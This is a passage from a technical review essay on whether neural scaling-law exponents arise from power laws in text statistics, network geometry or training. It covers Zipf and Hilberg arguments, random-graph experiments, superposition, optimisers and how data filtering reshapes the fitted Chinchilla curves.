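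| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Context exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent for data | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, five smallest samples | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, all samples used in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 samples) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 samples) |

The agreement is good, and the formula has no adjustable number that the team could have tuned afterwards to improve it. The formula also correctly predicts that the loss falls faster with more stories than with more Wikipedia articles.

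The team also tested the mechanism by plotting the loss separately for each context length. The curves differed considerably, but they fell almost on top of one another when the team rescaled the axes using the measured γ and β, as they should if each distance becomes useful at its own threshold of data. The Llama-style network was an exception, because its curves lined up best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. The team did not explain why this network's actual loss still followed the predicted exponent of 0.185, when a β of 0.65 would imply 0.25.

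The strength of the agreement depends partly on choices made while fitting. On WikiText the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the team used the first because their models' horizons fell in that range. They ignored a bump in the correlations at around ten tokens. Only the first three context lengths gave a reliable γ for WikiText. These choices are defensible and the paper reports them, but the resulting prediction is loose. The ± in the table is one standard error, so a 95 percent range for WikiText runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.19. Across that range, ten times as much text removes between 19 and 35 percent of the reducible loss. The prediction for TinyStories is tighter, but the observed exponent drifts downwards as larger samples are included in the fit.

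The team also had to train models before it could obtain γ. Nobody can count all the possible contexts of even ten tokens, so the team estimated γ from the losses of its best-trained networks. The calculation isn't circular, because γ describes how the loss changes with context length at a fixed amount of data, whereas the prediction concerns how the loss changes with the amount of data. Other kinds of model, including one based on counting sequences, gave similar values of γ on TinyStories. An older estimate, made with compression software instead of trained networks and mostly on news articles, put γ at 0.23. Combined with WikiText's β, that gives an exponent of 0.12, a little below what the team observed. A fairer check would run the compression software on WikiText itself.

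A subtler problem is that the theory describes the reducible loss, L − E, while the published fits appear to be straight lines through the total loss, like those of Kaplan's team. This can change an exponent a lot. With the refitted Chinchilla constants and a model so large that its size adds nothing to the loss, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.37 between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, but a line through the total loss has a slope of only 0.10. The 0.141 for WikiText is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.28 or 0.37 from the Chinchilla data. Another difference is that Hoffmann's models saw most of their text only once, so more data also meant more training steps, whereas the networks in this test went over the same text at least eight times.

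GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) finds that entropy grows differently with length in machine-written text than in human text, and that the difference is large for recent GPT models. So the formula has succeeded on one collection of human text and one of machine text, with transformers of fairly similar design. The code is public, but the comparisons published so far seem to come only from the team itself.

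### From Zipf's law to neural scaling

Dębowski, a mathematician and linguist at the Polish Academy of Sciences, starts with something much easier to measure, the frequency of words. His chain connects four laws:

| Law | In words | Formula | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf's law | The frequency f of the k-th most common word falls with its rank | f(k) ∝ k^−z | z ≈ 1 |
| Heaps' law | The number V of different words in a text grows more slowly than its length t | V(t) ∝ t^v | v ≈ 0.8 |
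| Hilberg's hypothesis | A text's total entropy H(t) exceeds E per word by an amount that grows more slowly than the text | H(t) − E·t ∝ t^w | w ≈ 0.8 |
| Neural scaling | The reducible loss falls with the amount of training text | L(t) − E ∝ t^−(1−w) | 0.095 (Kaplan), 0.28 to 0.37 (Chinchilla data) |

Researchers have measured all four, at least roughly. The assumptions lie in the steps between them.

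Heaps' law can be derived from Zipf's law. A word that makes up one in a thousand words of a text will probably appear within the first thousand words or so. After t words, a reader has therefore met most words with a frequency above 1/t. By Zipf's law there are about t^(1/z) of these, so v = 1/z. The simplest proof assumes that each word is drawn independently of the others, but real words come in bursts, since a text that mentions a volcano once will probably mention it again soon. Dębowski therefore also proves a lower limit on vocabulary growth under a weaker condition, which restricts how much one appearance of a word can raise the chance of another. The measured exponents fit v = 1/z only loosely. A v of 0.8 requires a z of 1.25, but z is usually estimated at about 1, and the proof holds only if z is above 1. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram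 Model*, measured a z of 0.935 on a smaller WikiText collection and 0.944 on OpenWebText, a large set of web pages.

The step from Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis is the boldest. Dębowski assumes that a text can be rewritten as a series of statements, called a Santa Fe process, in which each statement names a fact and says whether it is true. The first time a fact comes up, the reader can't predict the answer, so the statement carries new information. When the fact comes up again, the reader already knows the answer. The information a long text reveals therefore grows with the number of different facts it mentions. That number grows as vocabulary does in Heaps' law, so w = v. This assumes that no fact can be fully worked out from earlier ones, and that which facts come up doesn't depend on the answers. Nobody has measured whether language can be broken up like this, and Dębowski calls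 it a mathematical abstraction that he hopes to replace with something more general. The values of v and w both come out at about 0.8, which is encouraging but only weak support for such a specific picture.

If the extra information in a text grows as t^w, the next word adds approximately the derivative of that amount, which is proportional to t^−(1−w). No model trained on only the first t words can predict this part, so its reducible loss must be at least that large. This theorem covers a very wide range of texts and does not assume a Santa Fe process. Similarly, a model that can store only N units of information can hold no more facts than a text of about N^(1/w) words contains, so its reducible loss falls no faster than N^(−(1−w)/w).

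With w at 0.8, the exponents are 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size. The formulas are the same as in Michaud's theory of discrete skills, with facts in place of skills. Dębowski notes that Kaplan's values, 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size, are much smaller. They are still consistent with the theorem, which sets a lower limit on the loss and therefore an upper limit on the exponents, because real models may improve more slowly. But the values from the Chinchilla data exceed these limits. Hoffmann's are 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size, and the refit gives 0.37 for data. If the theorem applies to those models, w must be lower than 0.8 for their training text. This is quite possible, because the figure of 0.8 comes from a compression program that predicts text less well than a modern language model.

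The first work's measurements partly support this explanation when they are put into the second work's theorem. If H(n) − E falls as n^−γ, the total excess over a text of length t grows as t^(1−γ), so w = 1 − γ. The data exponent can then be at most γ, which is 0.265 for WikiText and 0.325 for TinyStories. The predicted exponents, 0.141 and 0.185, are well below these limits, but Hoffmann's 0.28 is slightly above the WikiText limit, and the refit's 0.37 is above both. Since Hoffmann's team trained on a different mixture of text, we can't tell whether the theorem has failed or that mixture has a larger γ.

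Dębowski treats his results as constraints on learning curves and says that they do not predict exact exponents. His treatment of computing power is the least secure part, because he represents it by an amount of information and concedes that calculation time would be a more appropriate measure. His work is therefore a good argument that power laws in language limit how fast any model can learn from text, but much weaker evidence that they determine the rate at which today's models learn.

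### Would the exponents hold at larger scale?

Both derivations rely on Hilberg's hypothesis, so it matters whether entropy follows a power law over long distances. The horizons in the WikiText and TinyStories experiments were only a few tens of tokens. With the measured values of β, ten thousand times as much text would lengthen them by a factor of 130 to 190, to several thousand tokens. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how well four language models predict text at about that range. On the web pages of C4, the loss kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, so distant text helps prediction. But the loss fell much more slowly than the results for short contexts would suggest, and for poetry it seemed to level off.

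Other papers differ on the exact curve. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits most of the measurements by Scheibner's team with a theory based on random grammars, although for two of the models the loss at first fell faster than a power law. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* finds that the best-fitting formula for the growth of entropy in natural texts depends on the length of the text, and a logarithmic form may fit better than a pure power law.

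The rate at which correlations weaken also changes with distance. Scheibner and colleagues found that the mutual information between characters in C4, a measure of how much one reveals about another, falls at long range with an exponent of only 0.12. For weak correlations, mutual information is proportional to the square of the correlation, so this corresponds to a β of about 0.06, compared with 0.88 and 0.94 in the short-range measurements. The figures may not be strictly comparable, because the long-range one is for characters and the others are for tokens. But if β did drop this far, extending the horizon tenfold would require only about a third more training text. The loss would then depend mainly on how quickly the network learned to use the context within the horizon. That speed is δ, which cannot be calculated from the statistics of the text. So even if the formula is right at small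 scale, we cannot simply extend its exponent to models trained on trillions of tokens.

The most direct challenge comes from Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They accept that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 match early language-model training, but argue that the exponent is later about one third regardless of the text. They attribute this value to the way a network turns its outputs into probabilities, and argue that the data mainly change the constants. Their formula fits the losses of Pythia, Chinchilla and a third family of models well. When they fitted the exponent for training time freely on four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

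The difference between TinyStories and WikiText is some evidence against a single exponent for all text, at least at small scale. When Cagnetta's team fitted the same number of samples for both, from five to eight, the observed ranges did not overlap, but they did overlap when the fit included all 12 TinyStories samples. However, if the published fits leave the irreducible loss in, two texts with the same true exponent could show different slopes just because one is less predictable. Researchers could settle the question by training large enough networks on several kinds of text, subtracting the irreducible loss in the same way for each, and checking whether the exponents follow γ/(2β) or settle near one third. Liu and Gore themselves call for more verification in their position paper, so the question is still open.

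### What the text has not yet supplied

The biggest gap is the exponent for model size. Cagnetta and colleagues deliberately made their networks large enough that size didn't matter, and Dębowski gives only an upper bound. Enoch and Dohmatob derive how the error falls with a model's width directly from Zipf's law, and their curves closely match experiments on WikiText-2 and OpenWebText. But their model predicts each token only from the one before it and uses fixed random features. Its behavior also depends strongly on whether the Zipf exponent is above or below 1. If the exponent is below 1, then in the limit of a huge vocabulary, widening the model barely helps until its width is a sizeable fraction of the vocabulary. Both measured Zipf exponents are just below 1, so the simple power law for model size doesn't follow from them. Liu and Gore's exponent of one third is close to the 0.34 and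 0.35 fitted to the Chinchilla data, but they derive it from their account of the network, not from measurements of the text.

Neither derivation predicts the constants A, B and E in the Chinchilla formula, so developers still have to fit them to the losses of trained models. An exponent of 0.141 means that ten times the text removes 28 percent of the reducible loss, but a developer also needs to know how large that loss is to begin with. Cagnetta and colleagues expect different architectures to share an exponent while differing, perhaps substantially, in these constants. They also point out that in a simple artificial language, convolutional networks (a design common in image recognition) can learn faster than their theory allows, because they apply the same rule at every position. If a design could also learn faster than the theory allows on real text, the exponent itself would improve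 with no change in the data.

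## Do scaling laws appear when the data have no power law?

Millidge, Michaud and Dębowski all start with a power law in the data and derive one in the loss. This shows that a power law in the data is enough to produce a scaling law, but not that it is necessary. To test whether it is necessary, researchers can train transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on data without a power law and see whether the loss still follows one.

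### Random walks on a graph

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, ran this test with random walks. They took 8,192 nodes and linked about 53,000 pairs of them at random, which makes an Erdős–Rényi graph. A walker starts at one node, moves to one of its neighbours with equal probability, and repeats this about 50 times. The list of visited nodes serves as a text in which every node is a token. The only thing to learn from these texts is which nodes are neighbours. A node has 13 neighbours on average, so the irreducible loss is about 2.6, roughly the natural logarithm of 13.

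These data lack the power laws that the earlier theories rely on. Most nodes have a similar number of neighbours, so there is no token like "the" in English, which is far more common than other words. Correlations between positions in the walk decay exponentially, and the spectrum of the graph's adjacency matrix doesn't follow a power law either.

The loss of two-layer transformers nevertheless followed a scaling law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the losses better than an exponential curve, with a squared error about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data. This rules out the exponential curve but not every other alternative. The team also found that the fitted values were sensitive to the range of points included.

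Sampling noise alone gives a power law in the amount of data for any finite table of probabilities, which makes the law for data less surprising. A program that counts how often each node follows each other node estimates every probability with an error proportional to D^−1/2. The reducible loss grows as the square of that error, so it falls as 1/D. The transformers' loss fell more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75 instead of 1.

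The power law in model size is harder to explain. The graph allows about 107,000 steps, counting each link in both directions. Even a transformer 128 units wide, the narrowest the team lists for such experiments, has over a million parameters in the table that stores its tokens, so the small networks probably did not lack the capacity to represent the steps. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that a small network can often represent the answer but that training fails to find it. They add that choosing the best training method for each size might remove the power law in model size.

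The team then moved from graphs to real text in steps. First they generated text in which each token depends only on the one before it, using the frequencies of token pairs (bigrams) in FineWeb-edu, a large collection of educational web pages. Next they sampled text from small transformers that they had trained on those pages, and finally they used the pages themselves. Two-layer transformers learned each kind of data:

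| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| The same graph, with unequal probabilities | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Text generated from token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

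The exponent for model size nearly halves once a token depends on more than the token before it. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a steady decline in the exponent as the data become more like natural language, but the last two changes are small compared with the spread of about 0.1 within each row. Text from a four-layer transformer gave nearly the same results as text from a two-layer one, perhaps because the two-layer networks could not capture the difference.

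Adding a power law to the graph, so that a few nodes had very many links, made little difference to the results and slightly worsened the fit for model size. But the text generated from token pairs, whose frequencies roughly follow a power law, gave the cleanest fits. A power law in the data may therefore help to produce a clean scaling law without being required for one.

Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that scaling laws are a generic feature of learning to predict sequences, and that the field needs explanations other than power laws in the data. They don't rule out that a power law develops inside the network during training and produces the one in the loss. They also warn that the results on graphs depended on careful tuning, whereas those on language were more robust.

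### Too many features for the space

One possible explanation of this kind is geometric. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. A model with a width of a few thousand must represent more than fifty thousand tokens and an unknown number of concepts. It does this through superposition, storing more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap.

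Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a small network that compresses a list of features into m numbers and then tries to recover it. In m dimensions, only m directions can be at right angles to one another. If the network stores n features as arrows of equal length, with n larger than m, some of the arrows must overlap. The largest squared overlap is at least

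(n − m) / (m(n − 1)) ≈ 1/m, when n is much larger than m

For 50,000 features, this minimum is 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 at a width of 2,000. When one feature is active, the overlap adds error to the values the network reads off for the other features. The loss grows as the square of this error, so it falls as 1/m, and doubling the width halves it whatever the features are.

Without superposition, the network stores the m most common features perfectly and ignores the rest. Its loss is the total frequency of the ignored features, as in Michaud's theory of skills. If the i-th feature has a frequency proportional to i^−q, with q above 1, the loss falls as m^−(q−1). For q = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13 percent.

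Liu and colleagues switched superposition on and off by changing weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the parameters or, when negative, makes them grow. They tried frequencies that fell as a power law, exponentially and in a straight line. With little superposition, the loss followed a power law only when the frequencies did. With strong superposition, it followed a power law in all three cases, with exponents near 1. The measured exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(q − 1), so it depended on the frequencies only when they fell very steeply, with q above 1.5. The team observed this rule but did not derive it.

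They also examined four public families of real language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and studied the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into predictions. The squared overlaps between tokens fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and the Chinchilla data implied 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies have a q of about 1, and at that value the version without superposition would predict almost no improvement with width. If tokens are the right features to count, the measurements clearly favour superposition.

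But larger models in these families are usually both wider and deeper, so a fit to width alone includes the gains from depth in the effect of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their small network has no transformer layers and that these must contribute to the loss. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), accepts the match as support for one interpretation of the last layer, but not as proof of what causes the loss to scale throughout the network.

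Later work also gave the data a larger role. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that the 1/m law holds only above a critical width. Narrower networks drop some features entirely, and their loss falls slowly, in a way that depends on the data. The critical width is roughly proportional to k·ln(n/k), where k is the average number of features active at once, and it is higher when some features are much more common than others. The geometry therefore sets the exponent only above a width that depends partly on the data.

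Liu and Gore extend the argument to the whole scaling law by proposing that the loss also falls as 1/depth, because the layers of a transformer perform similar functions and their errors average out. The number of parameters, N, is about 12 times the width squared times the depth. For a given N, the loss is lowest when width and depth stay in proportion, so both grow as N^(1/3) and the loss falls as N^(−1/3).

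*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* derives the exponent of one third for training time from a separate mechanism. A network turns its outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them, so it needs very large outputs to give a token a probability near one. In the relevant range, the reducible loss is proportional to 1/g, where g is the typical size of the outputs, and g grows at a rate proportional to 1/g². Hence g³ grows in proportion to training time τ, and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). This holds only when the correct probabilities are usually concentrated on a few tokens. With flatter probabilities, the loss in the same small model fell almost exponentially. The theory therefore assumes that the data have peaked distributions, but not that they follow a power law.

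The random graphs gave exponents of 0.67 to 1.03 for model size and about 0.7 for data, whereas both should have been about one third if these exponents were the same for all data. Liu and Gore expect their formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, so it may not apply to two-layer networks. Still, changing only the data changed the exponents a lot in the one experiment that tried it systematically, which is evidence against the view that data affect only the constants.

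### What architecture and optimiser can change

Researchers have generally assumed, as Ord does, that a better design lowers the constant in the scaling law but does not change the exponent. A better exponent would save a larger share of the compute as scale grows.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found examples of both. They trained several designs on web text with up to about 10^20 operations, tuning each one separately. Making the standard transformer deeper for its width cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.08 at every scale. But when they rescaled the signal between groups of layers and added back the output of an earlier group, the factor rose from 1.12 at 10^18 operations to 1.25 at 10^20. Another design started with fewer layers and copied some of them partway through training.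 Its factor rose from 1.30 to 1.55, and a further run with eight times the compute reached a slightly lower loss than the curve predicted.

These improvements are real but modest. An advantage that grows from 1.30 to 1.55 while compute grows a hundredfold corresponds to an exponent only about 4 percent larger. The team projects a factor of 2.7 at 10^25 operations, but its largest run used only slightly more than a ten-thousandth of that compute. Tuning also matters a lot. The network with the rescaled signal lost its advantage in the exponent when the team gave it the standard transformer's settings.

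Larger effects appear outside language. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work on networks that predict the forces between atoms. When a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it, and building this rule into networks changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. A network with the symmetry built in doesn't have to learn it from examples, so even perfect measurements of a dataset would not be enough to predict how fast every network can learn from it.

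The optimiser may matter too. Millidge's account assumes that a network learns strong patterns faster than weak ones, which is true of plain gradient descent. Other optimisers rescale each step to reduce this difference. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) compared several optimisers in Maloney's random-feature model, on artificial data with a power-law spectrum. With gradient descent, the exponent for model size was 0.12, so ten times as many features removed 24 percent of the loss. With the natural gradient, which equalises the learning speeds completely, the exponent was 0.31 and the same increase removed 51 percent. The difference in exponents was much smaller when the spectrum was flatter, as expected if it comes from neglecting weak patterns.

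However, gradient descent had only 2,000 steps, while the natural gradient solved the problem in a single calculation, so some of the gap may reflect unfinished training. The evidence from real language models is also mixed. Ramani and Jain cite one comparison in which Muon, a newer optimiser that partly equalises learning speeds, matched the standard AdamW with 52 percent of the compute. In another, the advantage of such optimisers shrank from a factor of 1.4 in small models to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, whereas a better exponent would have made it grow.

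The random-walk study also hints that the exponents depend on more than the text. On real web pages, Barkeshli and colleagues got an exponent for model size of 0.50 with one rule for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates to a network's width, but 0.35 with the standard rule. The two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. When they refitted the Chinchilla losses separately for each model size, the exponent for data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. Some of that variation is noise from fitting few points, but the exponent should not vary so much if it is a fixed property of the text.

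### Does the power law survive inside the network?

If a power law in the spectrum of the data caused the scaling law, it would have to survive the network's own processing, and the nonlinear function in each layer could destroy it. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* proves that the power law survives one layer with random weights, at least for data drawn from a bell curve and nonlinear functions that are polynomials. The spectrum keeps the same exponent, apart from a logarithmic factor. Simulations suggest that the same is true of ReLU, a function common in real networks that sets negative values to zero.

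This removes one possible objection to the data account, but the proof covers only untrained layers. In experiments with the small photographs of CIFAR-10, every layer of several image networks had a spectrum close to a power law, though the exponent changed. It was 1.35 for the photographs and, after training, 1.40, 1.46 or 1.53 for the last layer, depending on the architecture. The differences are small, and the logarithmic factor alone could produce shifts of that size.

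Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) argue in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that the covariance of the data can't be the only source of the power laws inside networks. If it were, different architectures trained on the same data should show the same exponents, but earlier measurements found that they don't. They derive a scaling law without a power law in the data, from the idea that a network's architecture restricts which patterns its features can form. Their derivation assumes that trained features behave like a particular family of random matrices, so it shows another possible cause of scaling laws but doesn't establish that this is the cause in language models.

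### Why would a model learn more than correlations?

Because a covariance matrix describes only pairwise relationships, an artificial text could have the same covariance spectrum as English but contain no grammar, facts or reasoning. If the covariance account is right, a model trained on this text should show the same scaling curve as one trained on English, yet it would be useful only for predicting more text like it. This leaves open why language models learn so much more than correlations.

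The covariance could influence how fast the loss falls without containing everything the model learns. In Michaud's puzzles, the networks had to tell whether three relevant digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Knowing only one or two of those digits reveals nothing about the answer, so a covariance matrix does not capture the solution. The networks still learned it, because training reinforces any regularity that improves a prediction, and their average loss fell as a power law.

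For real text, though, correlations between neighbouring tokens don't even explain how fast loss falls as models grow. Barkeshli and colleagues generated text from token pairs. It had nearly the same pair frequencies as the web pages, apart from the rarest pairs, but lacked any longer-range structure beyond what those pairs produce. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold removed 89 percent of the loss due to limited model size on the generated text, but only 68 percent on the real pages. A fuller test would also preserve correlations between distant tokens, since an explanation based on covariance could include them.

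So the simplest version of the data account, in which the law reflects only covariance, is probably wrong for language. Millidge's revised version avoids this objection because it depends on how much each level of detail helps prediction, and a level of detail can include patterns of any complexity.

### Do the data only set a limit?

Defenders of the data account can make the weaker claim that the data limit how fast the loss can fall, and that any good enough network reaches this limit. Researchers would then see similar curves from all good networks and worse curves from bad ones. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) comes close to this position. It calls scaling laws "statistical inevitabilities of learning from heavy-tailed data", meaning data in which rare things add up to a large share of the total. However, its exponents also depend on the optimiser.

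This defence can account for many of the results above. If a new architecture or optimiser improves the exponent, the older one had not reached the limit. The transformers on the random graph also fit this defence, since their exponent for data was 0.75, while simple counting achieves 1. Even the networks with built-in symmetry fit, if the limit depends on the assumptions built into a network as well as on the data.

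The scaling law for model size on the random graph is much harder to explain by the structure of the data. The data contain no power law that could produce one in the loss, and the networks seem to have had enough parameters to store every link. Any power law that developed inside the networks would have come from them and their training. The small model of superposition raises the same difficulty, because its loss fell as 1/m even when the feature frequencies followed no power law. A scaling curve alone is therefore poor evidence that the data contain a power law, although real text may well contain one that affects the curve.

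Like Millidge's concessions about architecture, this defence is hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any shortfall on the network. It can be tested only if someone calculates the limit first, as Cagnetta and colleagues did for the data exponent of two text datasets. If a well-trained network then clearly beat the calculated exponent, the calculation would be wrong.

An experiment to distinguish between these views would have to vary the data and the network independently. Researchers could construct several artificial languages with the same irreducible loss, some with power laws of different steepness and one with no power law. They could then train networks of many sizes on each language, varying width and depth separately, using at least two optimisers, and tuning each size individually. If the data determine the exponent, it should change from language to language but be the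 same for every good network. If superposition determines it, the loss should fall as 1/width in almost every language, and only the constants should change. If training causes the power law, the exponent should change with the optimiser, and the power law in model size might disappear with good enough tuning.

Barkeshli and colleagues have done part of this by changing the data while keeping the network's design fixed. Ramani and Jain propose another part, training models about the size of GPT-2 with AdamW and Muon, both on ordinary web text and on text altered to have a flatter spectrum. They predict that Muon's advantage will shrink on the altered text. To test superposition directly, researchers could change how much the features overlap in a real language model and check whether the loss changes by the amount the geometry predicts.

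## What happens to the law when people change the data?

If the structure of the data produces the scaling law, training on different data should produce a different law. Evidence of this would support Millidge's account. It would also weaken the claim that models follow one fixed, objective curve, because each collection of text would have its own curve, and people choose what goes into it. Liu and Gore, who attribute the exponents to the network, expect better data to improve only the constants.

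### Twenty-three versions of the web

*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The team, mostly at Meta, made 23 datasets from about 3 trillion tokens of English pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For 14 of them, the team filtered out offensive pages, garbled text or duplicates, or selected pages by sentence length or by PageRank, a score based on links to a page. For the other nine, a small language model rewrote pages as encyclopedia articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters, and the team used the rewritten pages alone or mixed with ordinary ones. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each dataset.

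Both exponents changed. In the table, the last three rows are separate treatments of the text in the third row.

| Training text | Zipf exponent | Exponent for size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting selection of web pages | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Offensive pages removed | 1.10 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Garbled text and stray code also removed | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Exact duplicates also removed | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
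| Near-duplicates also removed | 1.39 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Only pages with a low PageRank | 1.39 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Cleaning the text had mixed effects. After the team removed offensive pages, using ten times the parameters cut the size penalty by 63 percent instead of 55, but using ten times the text cut the data penalty by only 37 percent instead of 44.

Datasets with higher exponents also tended to have larger constants. For ordinary web pages, the fitted data penalty is 4,202/D^0.321, and for pages rewritten as questions and answers it is 1,586/D^0.291. At 200 billion tokens the rewritten text has the smaller penalty, 0.82 compared with 0.99, but its penalty falls more slowly, and the two penalties would be equal at around 100 trillion tokens. Curves for other datasets crossed too, so a developer who compares datasets in small experiments may pick one that does worse at full scale. Mixing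 rewritten and ordinary text worked better than using either alone.

The best ratio of training tokens to model parameters changed most. At the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the best model size differs by up to a factor of 14 between fits and the best token count by up to 13, so the best number of tokens per parameter varies by a factor of 182. If these fits are right, Hoffmann's 20 tokens per parameter is a good rule only for text like Hoffmann's. Removing exact duplicates left 83 percent of the text but, by the team's estimate, cut the compute needed for a given loss a hundredfold.

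I would not rely on these large factors.

The runs on filtered text used at most about 2 × 10^21 operations, so the advice for Llama 3.1's budget extrapolates by a factor of about 20,000. Mlodozeniec and Frei's equally good fits already disagreed widely at 300 times the largest run. The team also used the same peak learning rate for every model size, although Porian's team had shown that tuning each size separately can change an exponent. For the text without exact duplicates, the fitted irreducible loss is 0.05, which would make English almost perfectly predictable. For the text with exact duplicates, the published constants predict a loss of 8.6 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's formula predicts 2.5.

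Ardalani and colleagues recognised part of this problem. The standard formula gave an irreducible loss close to zero in 59 percent of their pairings of training and test text. They added a term that pulls the irreducible loss towards a plausible value, which lowered that share to 3 percent. The differences between datasets remained. The evidence that data can change the exponents is therefore fairly good for models of this size, but the factors of 100 and 182 are rough guesses.

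The results count against simple theories of how data determine the exponents. The last two datasets in the table have almost the same Zipf exponent, but their exponents for data are 0.24 and 0.18. Across twelve datasets, the Zipf exponent had practically no correlation with the exponent for data and a weak negative correlation (−0.37) with the exponent for model size. Michaud's theory concerns the frequencies of skills, which may differ from those of tokens, so it could still be right. But developers can't use token counts to predict how a filter will change the curve.

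Liu and Gore's distinction between early and late training could reconcile the two views, since they expect the data to affect the exponent only until a model's predictions become concentrated on a few tokens. Ardalani's results fit this loosely. Runs on filtered text used at most 40 billion tokens and gave data exponents of 0.18 to 0.25, while runs on question-and-answer text used up to 200 billion tokens and gave 0.29 to 0.34. The two groups of runs also covered different model sizes, so longer training may not explain the difference.

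### Could better examples beat the power law?

Returns diminish partly because most new examples repeat what a model has already learned, so discarding redundant examples might let a developer escape the power law altogether, rather than just improve its exponent. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this idea for a perceptron, a simple network that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A "teacher" perceptron labels random points, and a "student" tries to find the teacher's boundary from them. The student's error falls as 1/P, where P is the number of random points. Points far from the teacher's boundary add little because almost any reasonable boundary classifies them correctly, whereas points close to it narrow down where it can lie.

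Suppose the student trains only on the fraction f of points closest to the boundary. If f stays fixed while the pool grows, the error falls exponentially at first and then returns to the 1/P law. If f shrinks as the pool grows, each added point keeps supplying about the same amount of information, and the error falls at least exponentially with the number of points kept. Reducing the error from a tenth of its original value to a hundredth takes ten times as many points under the 1/P law, but only twice as many under an exponential law.

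This works only if the student can tell which points are close to the boundary. If it ranks them using a boundary that is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24 percent of a large pool brings no further gain, and the power law returns. At 20 degrees the limit is 46 percent. When examples are scarce, keeping the easiest ones works better. The exponential law also applies only to the number of points kept, and the pool has to grow even faster than that number. So the method saves training compute but would not help a developer who has run out of text.

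Sorscher and colleagues then trained image classifiers on three collections of labelled pictures and again found that errors fell faster than a power law over the range they tested. But on ImageNet, the largest collection, they could discard only about 20 percent of the pictures without losing accuracy, and most of the ten ranking methods they compared did poorly. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that such methods fail when they keep 30 percent of the data or less, which is where the largest gains should appear.

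Sorscher and colleagues left language models for later work, and nobody seems to have shown exponential scaling in a large one since. Recent evidence suggests that filtering can hurt larger models if they train for long enough. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl with five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text. Each model could train on the same text many times. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. They even benefited from extra pages with the words in random order.

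Filters are still useful. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to estimate that an unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens could overtake a standard filtered version at about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 3. Below that, a developer doesn't have enough compute to learn from everything and gains by being selective. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that small sets of excellent text lack the diversity needed for pretraining.

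### Moving mathematics up the list

Curation can make a model more useful without changing any exponent. In Millidge's example, advanced mathematics first appears at rank one million in his ranked list of patterns in web text, so a model must learn roughly a million patterns before it can do any. If curators filter the web and add mathematical text until the same patterns appear at rank 100,000, the model needs to learn only a tenth as many, and Millidge concludes that the same ability takes about a tenth of the resources.

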